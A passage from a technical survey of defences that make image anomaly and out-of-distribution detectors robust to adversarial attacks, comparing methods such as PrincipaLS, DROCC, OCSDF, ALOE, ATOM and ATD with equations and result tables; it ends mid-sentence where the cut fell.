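For example, suppose there are only two channels and $u_V = (0.8, 0.6)$. If an attack shifts the code at one position by $(-0.3, 0.4)$, the shift's component along $u_V$ is $-0.24 + 0.24 = 0$, so the first step removes it completely. A shift of $(0.4, 0.3)$ points along $u_V$, so it passes through unchanged. An attacker who knows $u_V$ will aim for shifts along it, but these must also form a pattern across the grid that the eight stored maps can reproduce.

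The encoder changes throughout training, so the stored means and directions have to follow it. For each batch of images, the program computes new ones and mixes them into the old:

$$\{\mu, U\}^{t} = (1-\eta)\,\{\mu, U\}^{t-1} + \eta\, h(Z^t)$$

Here $h(Z^t)$ is the mean and principal components of the current batch. The mixing rate $\eta$ starts at 0.1 for the channel step and 0.001 for the position step. The stored values stay fixed after training, so an attacker can alter the eight numbers but not the stored components they multiply. Lo and colleagues combine this with the same adversarial training on normal images as before.

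PrincipaLS raises the plain autoencoder's AUROC under the two-sided PGD attack to 70.6% on MNIST, from 14.5% to 24.6% on CIFAR-10, and from 5.3% to 24.3% on MVTec AD. The CIFAR-10 and MVTec AD scores are still well below the 50% expected from random guessing.

Even on MNIST, the AUROC varies widely around its 70.6% average. It is 99.1% when the normal digit is 1, but 46.9% when it is 2 and 44.3% when it is 8. A detector with this average is also not usable as an alarm. At a threshold that classifies 95% of one class correctly, the attacked detector misclassifies 80.3% of the other, compared with 17.0% without an attack.

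The improvement isn't limited to the plain autoencoder. Lo and colleagues added PrincipaLS to all seven detectors, and under PGD the detectors scored between 59.9% and 74.1% on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, all seven scored within one percentage point of 25%.

The two attacks designed against PrincipaLS did no better than ordinary PGD. One was meant to make the latent code match before and after the PCA steps, and the other to push the rebuilt code away from that of the unaltered image. Ordinary PGD already follows the gradient through both PCA steps, so the extra objectives mostly made the optimization focus less on changing the anomaly score.

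### Why a smaller code helps

An autoencoder can do well in adversarial training on normal images either by copying its input or by ignoring the attacker's changes and redrawing a typical normal image. Redrawing also gives most anomalies a high score, but the training loss doesn't distinguish it from copying, and a code of 8,192 numbers is large enough to allow copying.

With only eight numbers to work from, the decoder can produce a limited range of images. Because it was trained on normal images, most of them look normal, so a disguised anomaly usually still leaves a large reconstruction error. The restriction therefore partly makes up for the lack of anomalies in training.

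The experiments fit this account fairly well. When 2 was the normal digit, PrincipaLS reconstructed attacked images of every digit as a 2. Its errors on normal images also rose, but a gap between normal and anomalous images remained. On MNIST, the AUROC under hiding attacks alone was 88.1% with PrincipaLS, 75.3% for adversarial training without it, and 93.9% for the undefended autoencoder. PrincipaLS therefore recovered most of what one-sided training had lost. On CIFAR-10, however, it beat the undefended autoencoder under hiding attacks, with 40.7% against 33.2%.

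The size of the code also affects detection. On MNIST under two-sided PGD, the channel step alone gave an AUROC of 56.6%, and adding the position step raised it to 70.6%. Keeping 64 directions per position instead of one lowered it to 55.7%. Storing one map instead of eight lowered it to 54.9%, presumably because the code was then too small for the decoder to redraw normal digits well.

Some of the benefit comes without adversarial training. When Lo and colleagues transferred attacks from another detector, PrincipaLS scored 90.7% if trained only on unaltered MNIST images and 86.6% if adversarially trained, while the undefended autoencoder scored 79.0%. This is limited evidence because transferred attacks are much weaker than white-box ones.

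The restriction assumes that the decoder can't draw anomalies from a few components of the normal data. That is reasonable when the normal images are 1s, which are little more than a stroke, but much less so when the normal data is more varied. When Lo and colleagues made both 0 and 2 normal, PrincipaLS reached an AUROC of only 41.2% under attack. Adversarial training alone raised the AUROC only from 5.1% to 5.2%.

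CIFAR-10 is harder still because photographs of airplanes differ in background, angle and colour, so a decoder working from eight numbers probably redraws even normal ones badly. On MVTec AD the normal images are more alike, but a defect may cover only a few pixels. Reconstructing a cracked bottle as an intact one then adds little to the total error, which an attacker can offset by making small errors elsewhere.

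Such a small code doesn't work for an image classifier. When Lo and colleagues inserted PrincipaLS into an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier, accuracy fell from 83.3% to 36.0% on unaltered images and from 51.2% to 30.6% under PGD.

Later papers often compare new detectors with PrincipaLS, but the scores depend heavily on the attack settings. Lo and colleagues use a budget of 2/255 and five PGD steps on MVTec AD. *PatchGuard*, which found in 2025 that newer industrial detectors remained vulnerable after adversarial training, uses a budget of 8/255 and 1,000 steps.

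### ARAE and Puzzle-AE

Two other autoencoders use adversarial training on normal images, but mainly to detect ordinary anomalies better. ARAE is meant to keep an autoencoder from reconstructing anomalies too well. Its training program searches for a small change to a normal image that moves the image's code as far as possible, then penalises the network for the movement. The hope is that a stable code will describe meaningful features, such as the shape of a digit.

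ARAE's robustness test attacked only normal images, so it measured resistance to false alarms. The attack also targeted the score only indirectly, by moving the image's code. When Lo and colleagues tried this attack on the undefended autoencoder, its AUROC on MNIST fell to 77.3%, compared with 5.1% under ordinary PGD. Their formula for the attack reverses the sign for anomalies, as usual, so the attacker tries to bring an anomaly's code closer to its original position. Because the code starts there, the attack cannot hide the anomaly.

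*Puzzle-AE* (Salehi, Eftekhar and colleagues, 2020) cuts each training image into four pieces and shuffles them so that at least two are out of place. It also removes the colour from one piece, or blacks the piece out if the image is greyscale. The network has to output the original image. This should require some knowledge of what normal images look like, so the network should reconstruct anomalies badly. At test time, the detector runs the network on every permitted shuffle of the image and scores the image by the largest error on simple datasets and the average error on complex ones.

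The network could also take shortcuts by matching edges or average brightness without learning anything about the object. Salehi and colleagues use the fast gradient sign method to disrupt these shortcuts during training. On unaltered images, Puzzle-AE reached an AUROC of 77.6% on MVTec AD and 72.5% on CIFAR-10, where ARAE reached 60.2%. They report that adversarial training improved results by only about 1% on datasets with obvious shortcuts, such as MNIST, and say it matters more for robustness.

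In their robustness test, Puzzle-AE withstood attacks better than ARAE and two other detectors, but the test was narrow. It used single-step attacks on normal images, with 8 as the only normal digit. Lo and colleagues later rebuilt ARAE and Puzzle-AE on a common architecture and tested them with two-sided PGD. Without an added defence, ARAE scored 13.3% on MNIST and Puzzle-AE 29.5%. Both beat the plain autoencoder's 5.1% but scored far below random guessing.

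### APAE

Goodge, Hooi and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection Under Adversarial Impact*, studied the opposite problem, in which an adversary tries to disguise anomalies as normal operation. Their data came from computer-controlled machinery, and the anomalies were physical attacks on it. They judged adversarial training inapplicable and built a defence that works at test time instead.

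An ordinary autoencoder computes its reconstruction in one pass, and a small change to the input can greatly alter the result. The Approximate Projection Autoencoder (APAE) starts with the encoder's code and adjusts it by gradient descent to bring the decoder's output closer to the input. Ideally, this finds the input's projection $f(x)$, the closest point to the input that the decoder can produce. APAE also rescales each feature's error so that features that are always hard to reconstruct don't dominate the score.

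An exact projection would come with a guarantee. Suppose an attacker moves $x$ to $y$. The point $f(x)$ is at least as close to $x$ as $f(y)$ is, so

$$\|x - f(x)\| \;\le\; \|x - f(y)\| \;\le\; \|x - y\| + \|y - f(y)\|$$

The score can therefore fall by no more than the distance the attacker moves the input. Swapping $x$ and $y$ gives the same limit for a rise. The limit applies to both hiding and false-alarm attacks, and it requires no examples of either.

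For images, the limit is rather loose. With brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, a change of 25/255 in each of 1,024 pixels adds up to a distance of about 3.1. The scores of a normal image and an anomaly would have to differ by about 6.3 before a two-sided attack to be sure of staying in the right order. Gradient descent also only approximates the projection, so APAE itself doesn't have the guarantee.

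Under the two-sided PGD attack of Lo and colleagues, APAE scored 10.4% on MNIST, 9.7% on CIFAR-10 and 5.8% on MVTec AD. It also processed fewer than a quarter as many images per second as the plain autoencoder. The attack was harsher than that of Goodge and colleagues, who attacked only anomalies. Lo and colleagues correctly object that adversarial training does apply to one-class detectors and substantially improves robustness when normal inputs are attacked too. But in their own MNIST results, adversarial training made hiding attacks more effective, which supports Goodge and colleagues on that kind of attack.

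A projection limits how fast the score can change, but it can't make an anomaly's score high. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* shows that autoencoders can perfectly reconstruct even anomalies far from the normal data. *Rethinking Structural Anomaly Detection* (2026) finds that reconstruction methods that behave more like projections detect ordinary defects markedly better than a standard autoencoder. Its examples include CutPaste and DRAEM, which train on both intact and artificially damaged images.

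## Searching for outliers just outside the normal data

An adversarial search can supply the anomalies that the training data lacks. The training program looks for points outside the normal data that the detector wrongly accepts, labels them as anomalies and trains the detector to reject them. *DROCC* (Goyal, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) starts this search from the normal examples. *Robust One-Class Classification with Signed Distance Function using 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Béthune, Novello and colleagues, 2023) starts it from random noise. Its network also limits how fast the score can change as the input changes, which gives a guarantee against attacks.

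### DROCC

DROCC (Deep Robust One-Class Classification) assumes that normal data lie on a low-dimensional surface, or manifold, within the space of all possible inputs. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels is a point in 3,072 dimensions, but photographs of airplanes vary in far fewer ways, so most random changes to the pixels move the point off the surface. DROCC also assumes that the surface is roughly flat over short distances and that the training examples cover it densely. If so, most points more than a small radius $r$ from every training example are anomalies.

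The training objective is

$$\min_\theta \; \lambda\|\theta\|^2 + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big[\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i), 1\big) + \mu \max_{\tilde{x}_i \in N_i(r)} \ell\big(f_\theta(\tilde{x}_i), -1\big)\Big]$$

The network's output $f_\theta$ is high for inputs it considers normal. The first term keeps the weights small, the second trains the network to accept each normal example $x_i$, and the third trains it to reject the worst point in a shell around that example:

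$$N_i(r) = \{\tilde{x} : r \le \|\tilde{x} - x_i\|_2 \le \gamma r\}$$

After initial training on normal examples alone, the program adds random noise to each example. It then takes several gradient steps that make the network more confident that the noisy point is normal. If a step moves the point outside the shell, the program rescales the point's displacement from the original example. With $r = 8$ and $\gamma = 2$, it stretches a displacement from length 5 to length 8 and shortens one from 20 to 16. Goyal and colleagues usually set $\gamma$ to 2, but for images they set it to 1, which reduces the shell to the surface of a sphere.

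A point 8 units from one airplane photograph may be only 3 units from another. The original definition of the shell excluded such points, but checking the distance to every training example took too much computation. Goyal and colleagues found that the search did not land on normal data in practice, and they gave the outliers a lower weight in case it did.

The search resembles a hiding attack, since it looks for outliers that the detector classifies as normal. But it covers only part of the two-sided objective. DROCC never trains on attacked normal images that keep their normal label, so it doesn't train against false-alarm attacks. It also searches only near the normal data. If airplanes are normal, a photograph of a horse may lie far beyond the shell, and training includes no attack that starts there.

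"Robust" in DROCC's name means resistant to representation collapse, in which a network gives every input the same features and so accepts everything. Training the network to reject points in the shell rules this out. Goyal and colleagues report AUROCs for unaltered test inputs.

### Choosing the radius

Goyal and colleagues scale each input value to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and recommend a radius near $\sqrt{d}/2$, where $d$ is the number of values, which gives about 28 for CIFAR-10. They then tuned the radius for each class, ending up with values from 8 for airplanes and automobiles to 40 for birds.

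If the radius is too large, the boundary is loose, and anomalies between the normal data and the shell can pass as normal. If it is too small, the outliers are almost identical to normal examples, so the network overfits or fails to train. Irrelevant inputs make the radius harder to choose. In one experiment, normal points followed a sine wave in two dimensions, and eight more dimensions contained only noise. The noise forced the radius up to $\sqrt{10}$, and the learned boundary no longer followed the wave.

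This is the problem of the threshold on a line again. Béthune and colleagues object to tuning settings class by class because it uses knowledge of the other classes that a real one-class problem does not provide. In a similar compromise in particle physics, *Universal Anomaly Detection at the LHC* (2024) trains DROCC only on ordinary collision events but uses known signals during validation to stabilise the training and guide the choice of settings.

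With tuned radii, DROCC's AUROC on CIFAR-10 averages 74.2% over the ten classes. Deep SVDD, an earlier one-class network trained to map normal data into a small sphere in feature space, averages 64.8%. Replacing DROCC's gradient search with random points at the chosen radius gives 69.3%, so the search accounts for about half of the gain. The search raises the AUROC for deer from 56.1% to 73.6% but makes almost no difference for cats, frogs or ships.

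DROCC also did well on data other than small photographs. It scored 98.2% on recordings of brain activity during epileptic seizures, and between 67.5% and 93.5% on ten classes of larger photographs from ImageNet. It scored only 70.2% on spoken keywords.

Goyal and colleagues built DROCC-LF, a variant of DROCC for cases where some anomalies are known. They trained it with the digit 0 as normal and 1 as the known anomaly, then added zeros with half their pixels blacked out to the test set as anomalies. At a threshold that let through 3% of anomalies, an ordinary classifier accepted only 54% of genuine zeros, while DROCC-LF accepted 99.4%. Training on known anomalies alone had not prepared the classifier to reject images that closely resembled zeros.

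### Distance as a score

Béthune and colleagues train their detector, OCSDF (One Class Signed Distance Function), to estimate how far an input lies from the edge of the normal region. Its score is this distance, counted as positive inside the region and negative outside, so a high score means the input is normal. If the normal inputs fill the interval from −1 to 1 on a line, the input 0 should score 1 and the input 3 should score −2.

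Such a score can never change by more than the input does. A network with this property is 1-Lipschitz:

$$|f(x) - f(z)| \le \|x - z\|_2 \quad \text{for all } x, z$$

The distance on the right is the ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the summed squared differences. Béthune and colleagues build the limit into the network's design. Its weight matrices are orthogonal, so they rotate or reflect lists of numbers without changing the distance between them. Its activation function sorts numbers within groups, which cannot move two lists further apart.

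They train it with the hinge Kantorovich-Rubinstein loss:

$$L(x, y) = \lambda \max\big(0,\; m - y f(x)\big) - y f(x)$$

with $y = +1$ for normal examples and $y = -1$ for outliers. The first part penalises any score that is not on the correct side of zero by at least the margin $m$. With $m = 1$ and $\lambda = 10$, a normal image that scores 0.4 has a loss of 6 − 0.4 = 5.6. At a score of 3, the penalty is gone and the loss is −3. The second part keeps rewarding higher scores for normal images and lower scores for outliers. An ordinary network could push these scores apart forever, but a 1-Lipschitz network can separate two scores only by the distance between their inputs. The pressure to use all of that distance turns the score into a distance. Béthune and colleagues' theorem gives the exact signed distance, shifted by $m$, if the outliers fill all the remaining space except for a gap of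 $2m$ around the normal data.

To find these outliers, the program starts with uniform random noise, which for images looks like television static. Static is too easy to reject, so the program moves it towards the boundary:

$$z \leftarrow z - \frac{\eta}{T}\,\frac{\nabla f(z)}{\|\nabla f(z)\|^2}\,\big(f(z) + m\big)$$

Each of the $T$ steps closes a fraction $\eta/T$ of the gap between the current score and the target of $-m$. For example, if the score starts at −5, the target is −1, $\eta = 1$ and $T = 4$, the first step raises the score by 1, to −4, and the next raises it by 0.75. The program draws $\eta$ at random between 0 and 1 for each outlier, so some stay far from the normal data while others come closer. It then trains the network to distinguish normal examples from these outliers, and repeats the search with the updated network.

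Some generated outliers may land inside the normal region. Béthune and colleagues assume that real examples are much more common there than generated ones, so the network still classifies the region as normal. On MNIST, searches that started from random noise sometimes produced recognisable digits, including some from classes that were not in the training data.

### A guaranteed bound on AUROC

Suppose an attacker can add any change $\delta$ with a total length of at most $\epsilon$. The Lipschitz condition gives

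$$f(x) - \epsilon \;\le\; f(x + \delta) \;\le\; f(x) + \epsilon$$

At worst, an attack lowers a normal input's score $f(x)$ by $\epsilon$ and raises an anomaly's score $f(z)$ by $\epsilon$. It therefore cannot reverse their order if $f(x) - f(z) > 2\epsilon$, and the share of test pairs with such a gap is a lower bound on the AUROC under attack. Béthune and colleagues call this bound the certified AUROC.

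For example, suppose three normal inputs score 2.0, 1.2 and 0.5, and three anomalies score 0.7, −0.2 and −1.4. Eight of the nine normal-anomaly pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 89%. With $\epsilon = 0.3$, seven pairs have a gap above 0.6, so the AUROC cannot fall below 78%. With $\epsilon = 1$, only three pairs have a gap above 2, so the guarantee falls to 33%, which is still valid but is below the 50% expected from guessing.

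The bound holds for both hiding and false-alarm attacks, whatever method the attacker uses. It resembles the limit for an exact projection in APAE, but OCSDF's network is built to satisfy the condition its bound requires. The bound also takes little compute. According to *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), certifying a classifier with a known Lipschitz constant takes one run of the model, whereas smoothing averages the output over many noisy copies of an input.

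Almost any standard network is Lipschitz for some constant $K$, and the gap then has to exceed $2K\epsilon$. But $K$ is usually unknown and can be very large. When Béthune and colleagues trained a conventional network on two-dimensional toy data, the constant was at least 1,421 on one of the five datasets.

Large certificates require large gaps between scores as well as a known Lipschitz constant. *1-Lipschitz Neural Distance Fields* (2024), which uses the same loss to represent curves and surfaces, points out that a 1-Lipschitz network cannot overestimate the true distance. It can still underestimate it. On images, the average slope of OCSDF's networks rarely exceeded 0.3, whereas a true distance function has a slope of 1. These lower slopes bring the scores closer together, which makes the certificates smaller.

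### OCSDF's own results

Béthune and colleagues first tested OCSDF on 19 tabular datasets whose training data included unlabelled anomalies. Its average rank among 15 methods was 7.1, while the best, Isolation Forest, averaged 4.5. For images, they trained on one class at a time. The table gives the certified AUROC and the AUROC under a PGD attack with the same limit on the total length of the change.

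| Budget (total length) | MNIST, certified | MNIST, attacked | CIFAR-10, certified | CIFAR-10, attacked | Deep SVDD on CIFAR-10, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 93.2% | 93.2% | 53.1% | 59.0% | 54.4% |
| 16/255 | 89.9% | 92.8% | 48.8% | 58.2% | 46.5% |
| 36/255 | 78.4% | 91.8% | 38.4% | 56.7% | 28.4% |
| 72/255 | 57.5% | 89.8% | 22.5% | 53.9% | 9.2% |
| 255/255 | – | 68.2% | – | 39.8% | 0.1% |

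Without an attack, the average AUROC was 95.5% on MNIST and 57.4% on CIFAR-10. The attacked figures come from a single training run, which is probably why two of the CIFAR-10 ones are higher than the clean average. On CIFAR-10, OCSDF's performance falls much more slowly under attack than Deep SVDD's, but its clean average is not far above the 50% expected from random guessing. Tuning the margin for each class raised that average only to 62.1%. When the researchers trained OCSDF on photographs of cats and tested it on dogs, the AUROC barely exceeded 55%.

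The true worst case lies between the certified and attacked figures, since the certificate may be too pessimistic and the attack may miss the most damaging change. At 72/255 on CIFAR-10, that range is 22.5% to 53.9%.

### The 2025 retest

Mirzaei and colleagues retested OCSDF as a baseline for their own detector, COBRA. They attacked both normal inputs and anomalies with 1,000 PGD steps from ten random starting points. OCSDF's AUROC fell from 58.7% to 31.3% on CIFAR-10, from 58.7% to 7.0% on MVTec AD and from 96.1% to 68.9% on MNIST. PrincipaLS, which never trains on outliers, scored higher under attack on all three: 33.2% on CIFAR-10, 24.4% on MVTec AD and 83.1% on MNIST.

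These scores do not contradict the certificate, mainly because the two budgets measure different things. As *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) explains, a certificate covers only changes within a specified norm and size. OCSDF's certificate limits the total length of the change. Mirzaei and colleagues limited the change to each value, to 4/255 on CIFAR-10 and 2/255 on MVTec AD. If all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image change by 4/255, the total length is

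$$\frac{4}{255}\sqrt{3072} \approx \frac{222}{255}$$

This is about three times the largest budget in the published certificates. Conversely, a certificate for a total length of 72/255 covers a change of only about 1.3 brightness levels in every value, and one for 8/255 covers about a seventh of a level. The mismatch grows with image size. In a 224-by-224-pixel colour photograph, a change of 2/255 in every value has a total length of about 776/255.

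The certified AUROC was also low. Even at 72/255, it guaranteed only that OCSDF's CIFAR-10 average would stay above 22.5%, so an average of 31.3% would be consistent with it.

However, the retest raises a doubt about the original attack. Every change of up to 4/255 per value also fits within a total length of 255/255, so on the same network the attack with the larger budget should do at least as much damage. But Béthune and colleagues' attack left an AUROC of 39.8%, compared with 31.3% in the retest. The difference may be because the two teams trained their networks separately, but the original attack may also have missed the worst changes. A stronger attack by Mirzaei and colleagues lowered the CIFAR-10 score further, to 26.9%, although Béthune and colleagues had argued that PGD was representative because different attacks tend to find the same changes on this type of network.

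### Is a nearby point an anomaly?

Both methods use distance between pixel values to decide what counts as an anomaly, which often disagrees with what people mean by one. For example, making every value 10 levels brighter in a 224-by-224-pixel colour photograph of an intact bottle produces an image about 3,880/255 away from the original. A scratch that changes 200 pixels by 100 levels in each colour produces an image only about 2,450/255 away, so the scratched bottle is closer to the original than the brighter intact one.

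Ruff and colleagues also note that semantic anomalies can lie very close to normal data in pixel space. Two photographs of completely different objects can be close together because their backgrounds are similar. This fits OCSDF's failure to tell cats from dogs. A detector can get a moderate score from the background alone. *Comparison of Anomaly Detectors* (2020) includes a deliberately naive detector that counts blue pixels. With airplanes as the normal class of CIFAR-10, it reaches an AUROC of 68%, and OCSDF reaches 68.2%.

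DROCC's assumption concerns most points in the shell, but its search selects the one that looks most normal. Most points at a distance of $\sqrt{d}/2$ from an airplane photograph are the same photograph covered in noise, and it is reasonable to call them anomalies. But brightening every value by half a standard deviation also moves the photograph by exactly $\sqrt{d}/2$, and the result is still an airplane. DROCC's search is more likely than random sampling to find such exceptions. The ban on points near other training examples would have removed some of them, at least where the examples are dense.

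Distance makes more sense when the inputs are a few well-chosen measurements. OCSDF ranked second of 15 methods on a tabular dataset of heart data with 21 features, although it came last on a speech dataset with 400. Béthune and colleagues accept that straight-line distance is often meaningful for tables but not for images. They also argue that an attacker can disguise only anomalies that are already close to normal, because extreme ones would need too large a change. That is reassuring if the anomalies farthest from normal are also the most serious, as they might be for an engine's temperature. But a hairline crack in a bottle may change an image less than a crooked label does and still be more dangerous.

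One remedy is to measure distance between features from another network, which can reflect the content of an image better than its pixels do. However, attackers alter pixels, and a small change in pixels can cause a large change in features, so the guarantee would still apply to their attacks only if the feature network also had a known and reasonably small Lipschitz constant.

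## Borrowing outliers from other datasets

A designer can take outliers from other image collections instead of searching for them around the normal data. If the normal data are airplane photographs, a photograph of a mailbox is an outlier, however close its pixel values are to those of an airplane photograph. Most of this work is on out-of-distribution detection, where the normal data have class labels.

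### Outlier exposure

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, were concerned with ordinary detection, without an attacker. They start with a classifier whose top-class probability serves as the score, so that a low value marks an anomaly. They then train it further with

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P^+}\big[-\log f_y(x)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mu}\Big[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log f_k(z)\Big]$$

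Here $f_k(z)$ is the probability that the network gives to class $k$, and $\mu$ is again the source of the outliers. The first part teaches the network to recognise the $K$ normal classes. The second part is smallest when the network spreads its probability evenly over those classes. On CIFAR-10, an outlier that gets 10% for every class has a loss of 2.3, while one that gets 91% for "airplane" and 1% for each other class has a loss of about 4.2.

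Hendrycks and colleagues took their outliers for CIFAR from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small pictures from the web, after removing every image that also appears in CIFAR. Training with these outliers raised the average AUROC from 89.3% to 97.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 73.1% to 87.9% on CIFAR-100. The test anomalies came from datasets not used in training. A classifier of house numbers learned to reject emojis, although its outliers were natural photographs. Normal images distorted with noise did not work as outliers, because the classifier memorised the noise pattern and did not get better at detecting other anomalies.

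*AOE* (2026) replaces the even spread with a softened version of the network's own prediction as the target. The even spread discards information about similarity, for example that a wolf looks more like a dog than like a truck.

Outlier exposure alone gives little protection against an attacker. In *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2020) attacked both normal images and anomalies, changing each pixel by at most one brightness level out of 255. The attack lowered the AUROC of an outlier-exposed CIFAR-10 network from 98.5% to 25.1%.

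### ACET: attacks on noise images

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, were already attacking outliers during training, but their outliers were noise. They had proved that networks built from ReLU units, a standard component, give arbitrarily high confidence to infinitely many inputs far from the training data. Their remedy, ACET (adversarial confidence enhancing training), adds this term to the classification loss:

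$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mu}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\max_k\,\log f_k(z+\delta)\Big]$$

PGD searches for the change to a noise image that makes the network most confident in any class, and training then lowers that confidence. Half of the noise images are random pixels and half are training images with their pixels shuffled, and all are blurred. PGD can change each pixel by up to 0.3 of the brightness range, or about 77 levels. Such large changes are safe because the altered noise still looks nothing like a photograph.

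On CIFAR-10, ACET raised the AUROC for attacked noise from 3.5% to 99.9%. Training on the same kind of noise without attacking it left the figure at 3.2%. ACET also improved detection of unaltered house numbers, from 85.0% to 98.1%. But training on attacked noise did not help with unaltered CIFAR-100 photographs, which resemble the normal ones. ACET scored 85.2% on them, compared with 85.6% for an ordinary network.

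Hein and colleagues saw it as a benefit that ACET also became less confident about attacked normal images, because a detector can then reject more of them. Chen and colleagues instead consider these rejections false alarms that training should prevent. A stop sign with slightly altered pixels is still a stop sign, and a car that rejects the image may fail to stop.

### ALOE: attacks on both sides

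Chen and colleagues' method, ALOE (adversarial learning with inlier and outlier exposure), attacks normal images as well as borrowed outliers:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P^+}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} -\log f_y(x+\delta)\Big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mu}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log f_k(z+\delta)\Big]$$

This is outlier exposure with an attack inside each term. PGD perturbs normal images to lower the probability of the correct class, and outliers to push the network's output away from equal probabilities for all classes. The outliers again come from 80 Million Tiny Images, and $\lambda$ is 0.5.

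Chen and colleagues also trained versions with parts of the objective removed. The table gives the AUROC on CIFAR-10, averaged over six datasets of anomalies, under a two-sided attack with a budget of 1/255.

| Training | No attack | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Normal images and outliers, neither attacked | 98.5% | 25.1% |
| Attacked normal images, no outliers | 87.2% | 66.7% |
| Attacked normal images, unaltered outliers | 97.8% | 78.4% |
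| ALOE: both attacked | 98.3% | 91.3% |

This order fits the argument that adversarial training needs examples from both sides. The order was the same on CIFAR-100, where the four figures under attack were 2.9%, 41.3%, 53.8% and 61.2%. Even at 91.3%, ALOE would be a poor detector, because a threshold that accepts 95% of the attacked normal images also accepts 54% of the attacked anomalies.

ALOE's training attack on normal images can raise the loss without causing a false alarm. If PGD makes the network confidently call a truck an airplane, the loss is high, but so is the top-class probability, so the detector still accepts the image. An attacker who wants a false alarm would try to spread the probability evenly across the classes, as Chen and colleagues' test attack does. ALOE therefore trains partly against misclassification instead of false alarms.

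### ATOM: choosing the outliers

Many pictures in a large web collection are too easy to be useful. Once a network can reject pictures that look nothing like its normal classes, training on more of them barely moves its decision boundary. The same research group addressed this with a second method, adversarial training with informative outlier mining (*ATOM*; Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020). Its classifier has an extra class for outliers, numbered $K+1$, and uses the probability of that class as the anomaly score.

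Before each pass through the training data, the program draws 400,000 random images from the collection and scores them with the current network. It sorts them from lowest score to highest, skips the first fraction $q$ of the list and trains on the next 100,000. For CIFAR-10, $q = 0.125$, so it skips 50,000 images. The network scores these as the most normal, and some are near-duplicates of CIFAR images, so it would be wrong to label them outliers. The program then attacks half of each batch with PGD.

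The table shows results on CIFAR-10 when only the anomalies are attacked. The last column gives the share of anomalies that pass as normal when the threshold accepts 95% of normal images.

| Training outliers | AUROC, no attack | AUROC, hiding attack | Attacked anomalies that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, attacked | 99.1% | 68.6% | 44.3% |
| Selected, not attacked | 99.3% | 1.2% | 99.9% |
| Selected, attacked (ATOM) | 99.2% | 88.9% | 20.6% |

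Without an attack, the three are almost indistinguishable, so clean scores reveal nothing about which will survive one.

Chen and colleagues attribute the gain to outliers near the boundary, but their CIFAR-10 results support this only weakly. With $q = 0.75$, the program trains on the easiest quarter of the images, and 21.9% of attacked anomalies pass, hardly more than with the recommended setting. With $q = 0$, it trains on the hardest quarter, including near-duplicates, and 36.8% pass. On this dataset, avoiding mislabelled outliers seems to matter more than finding difficult ones. The results support the explanation much better when house numbers are the normal data and the collection contains few of them. In that case, training on the hardest quarter gives an AUROC of 98.0% under attack, compared with 57.2% for the easiest quarter.

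They also prove that well-placed outliers can reduce the number of normal examples a detector needs. In one case with Gaussian data in $d$ dimensions, the number falls from roughly $d^{3/4}$ to $\sqrt{d}$. For $d = 10{,}000$, it drops from 1,000 to 100, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

### The 2022 re-evaluation

ALOE's main results used a budget of 1/255, and ATOM's tests included no attacks on normal images. Azizmalayeri and colleagues retested a wide range of detectors at 8/255, using PGD to attack the anomaly score directly, and trained the adversarial defences at the same budget. The anomalies came from eight datasets, including handwritten digits, flowers, birds and Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes.

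The table gives average AUROCs with CIFAR-10 as the normal data. It shows one of the stronger scoring rules for each network on which Azizmalayeri and colleagues tried several. The last row is their own method.

| Detector | No attack | Normal inputs attacked | Anomalies attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, no defence | 99.5% | 13.6% | 49.5% | 0.0% |
| Standard adversarial training | 80.5% | 46.8% | 50.8% | 20.8% |
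| HAT | 82.1% | 61.3% | 64.8% | 41.5% |
| OSAD | 82.7% | 54.4% | 55.4% | 25.1% |
| ALOE | 84.3% | 66.4% | 53.8% | 28.7% |
| ATOM | 98.3% | 15.6% | 44.7% | 6.7% |
| ATD | 94.3% | 83.7% | 86.2% | 69.3% |

Azizmalayeri and colleagues summarise this by saying that almost all earlier methods do worse than random detection. All of them do when the attacker alters both sides. When the attacker alters only one side, HAT, OSAD and ALOE stay above 50%, though not by enough to be useful. Azizmalayeri and colleagues consider the one-sided tests more realistic.

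A weak attack can make a detector look more robust than it is. One example is OSAD (open-set adversarial defence), which adds denoising layers to a classifier and trains on attacked normal images. Its designers tested it with attacks on the predicted class. Such an attack leaves its detection AUROC at 81.3%, but a PGD attack on the anomaly score of the same normal images leaves it at 54.4%.

The results for HAT (helper-based adversarial training) cast doubt on the idea that borrowed outliers are what matters. HAT is a defence for image classifiers, designed to lose less accuracy on unaltered images than standard adversarial training, and it uses no outliers in training. Yet it beats ALOE when both sides are under attack. ALOE also loses its advantage over training with unaltered outliers, scoring 37.3% against 51.4% at a budget of 4/255 with the same scoring rule. One possible reason is that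 training against larger changes reduces accuracy on the normal classes, which Azizmalayeri and colleagues consider important for detection. Outliers would then help only if the network can still classify the normal images.

### ATD: robust features and generated outliers

Azizmalayeri and colleagues built their Adversarially Trained Discriminator (ATD) around HAT. They train a HAT classifier on the normal classes, remove its last layer and use the rest, $f_\theta$, to turn images into features. A small second network, the discriminator $\mathcal{D}$, receives the features and outputs a high value for normal images. A generator $G$ turns random numbers $u$ into artificial features and tries to make the discriminator accept them. The objective is

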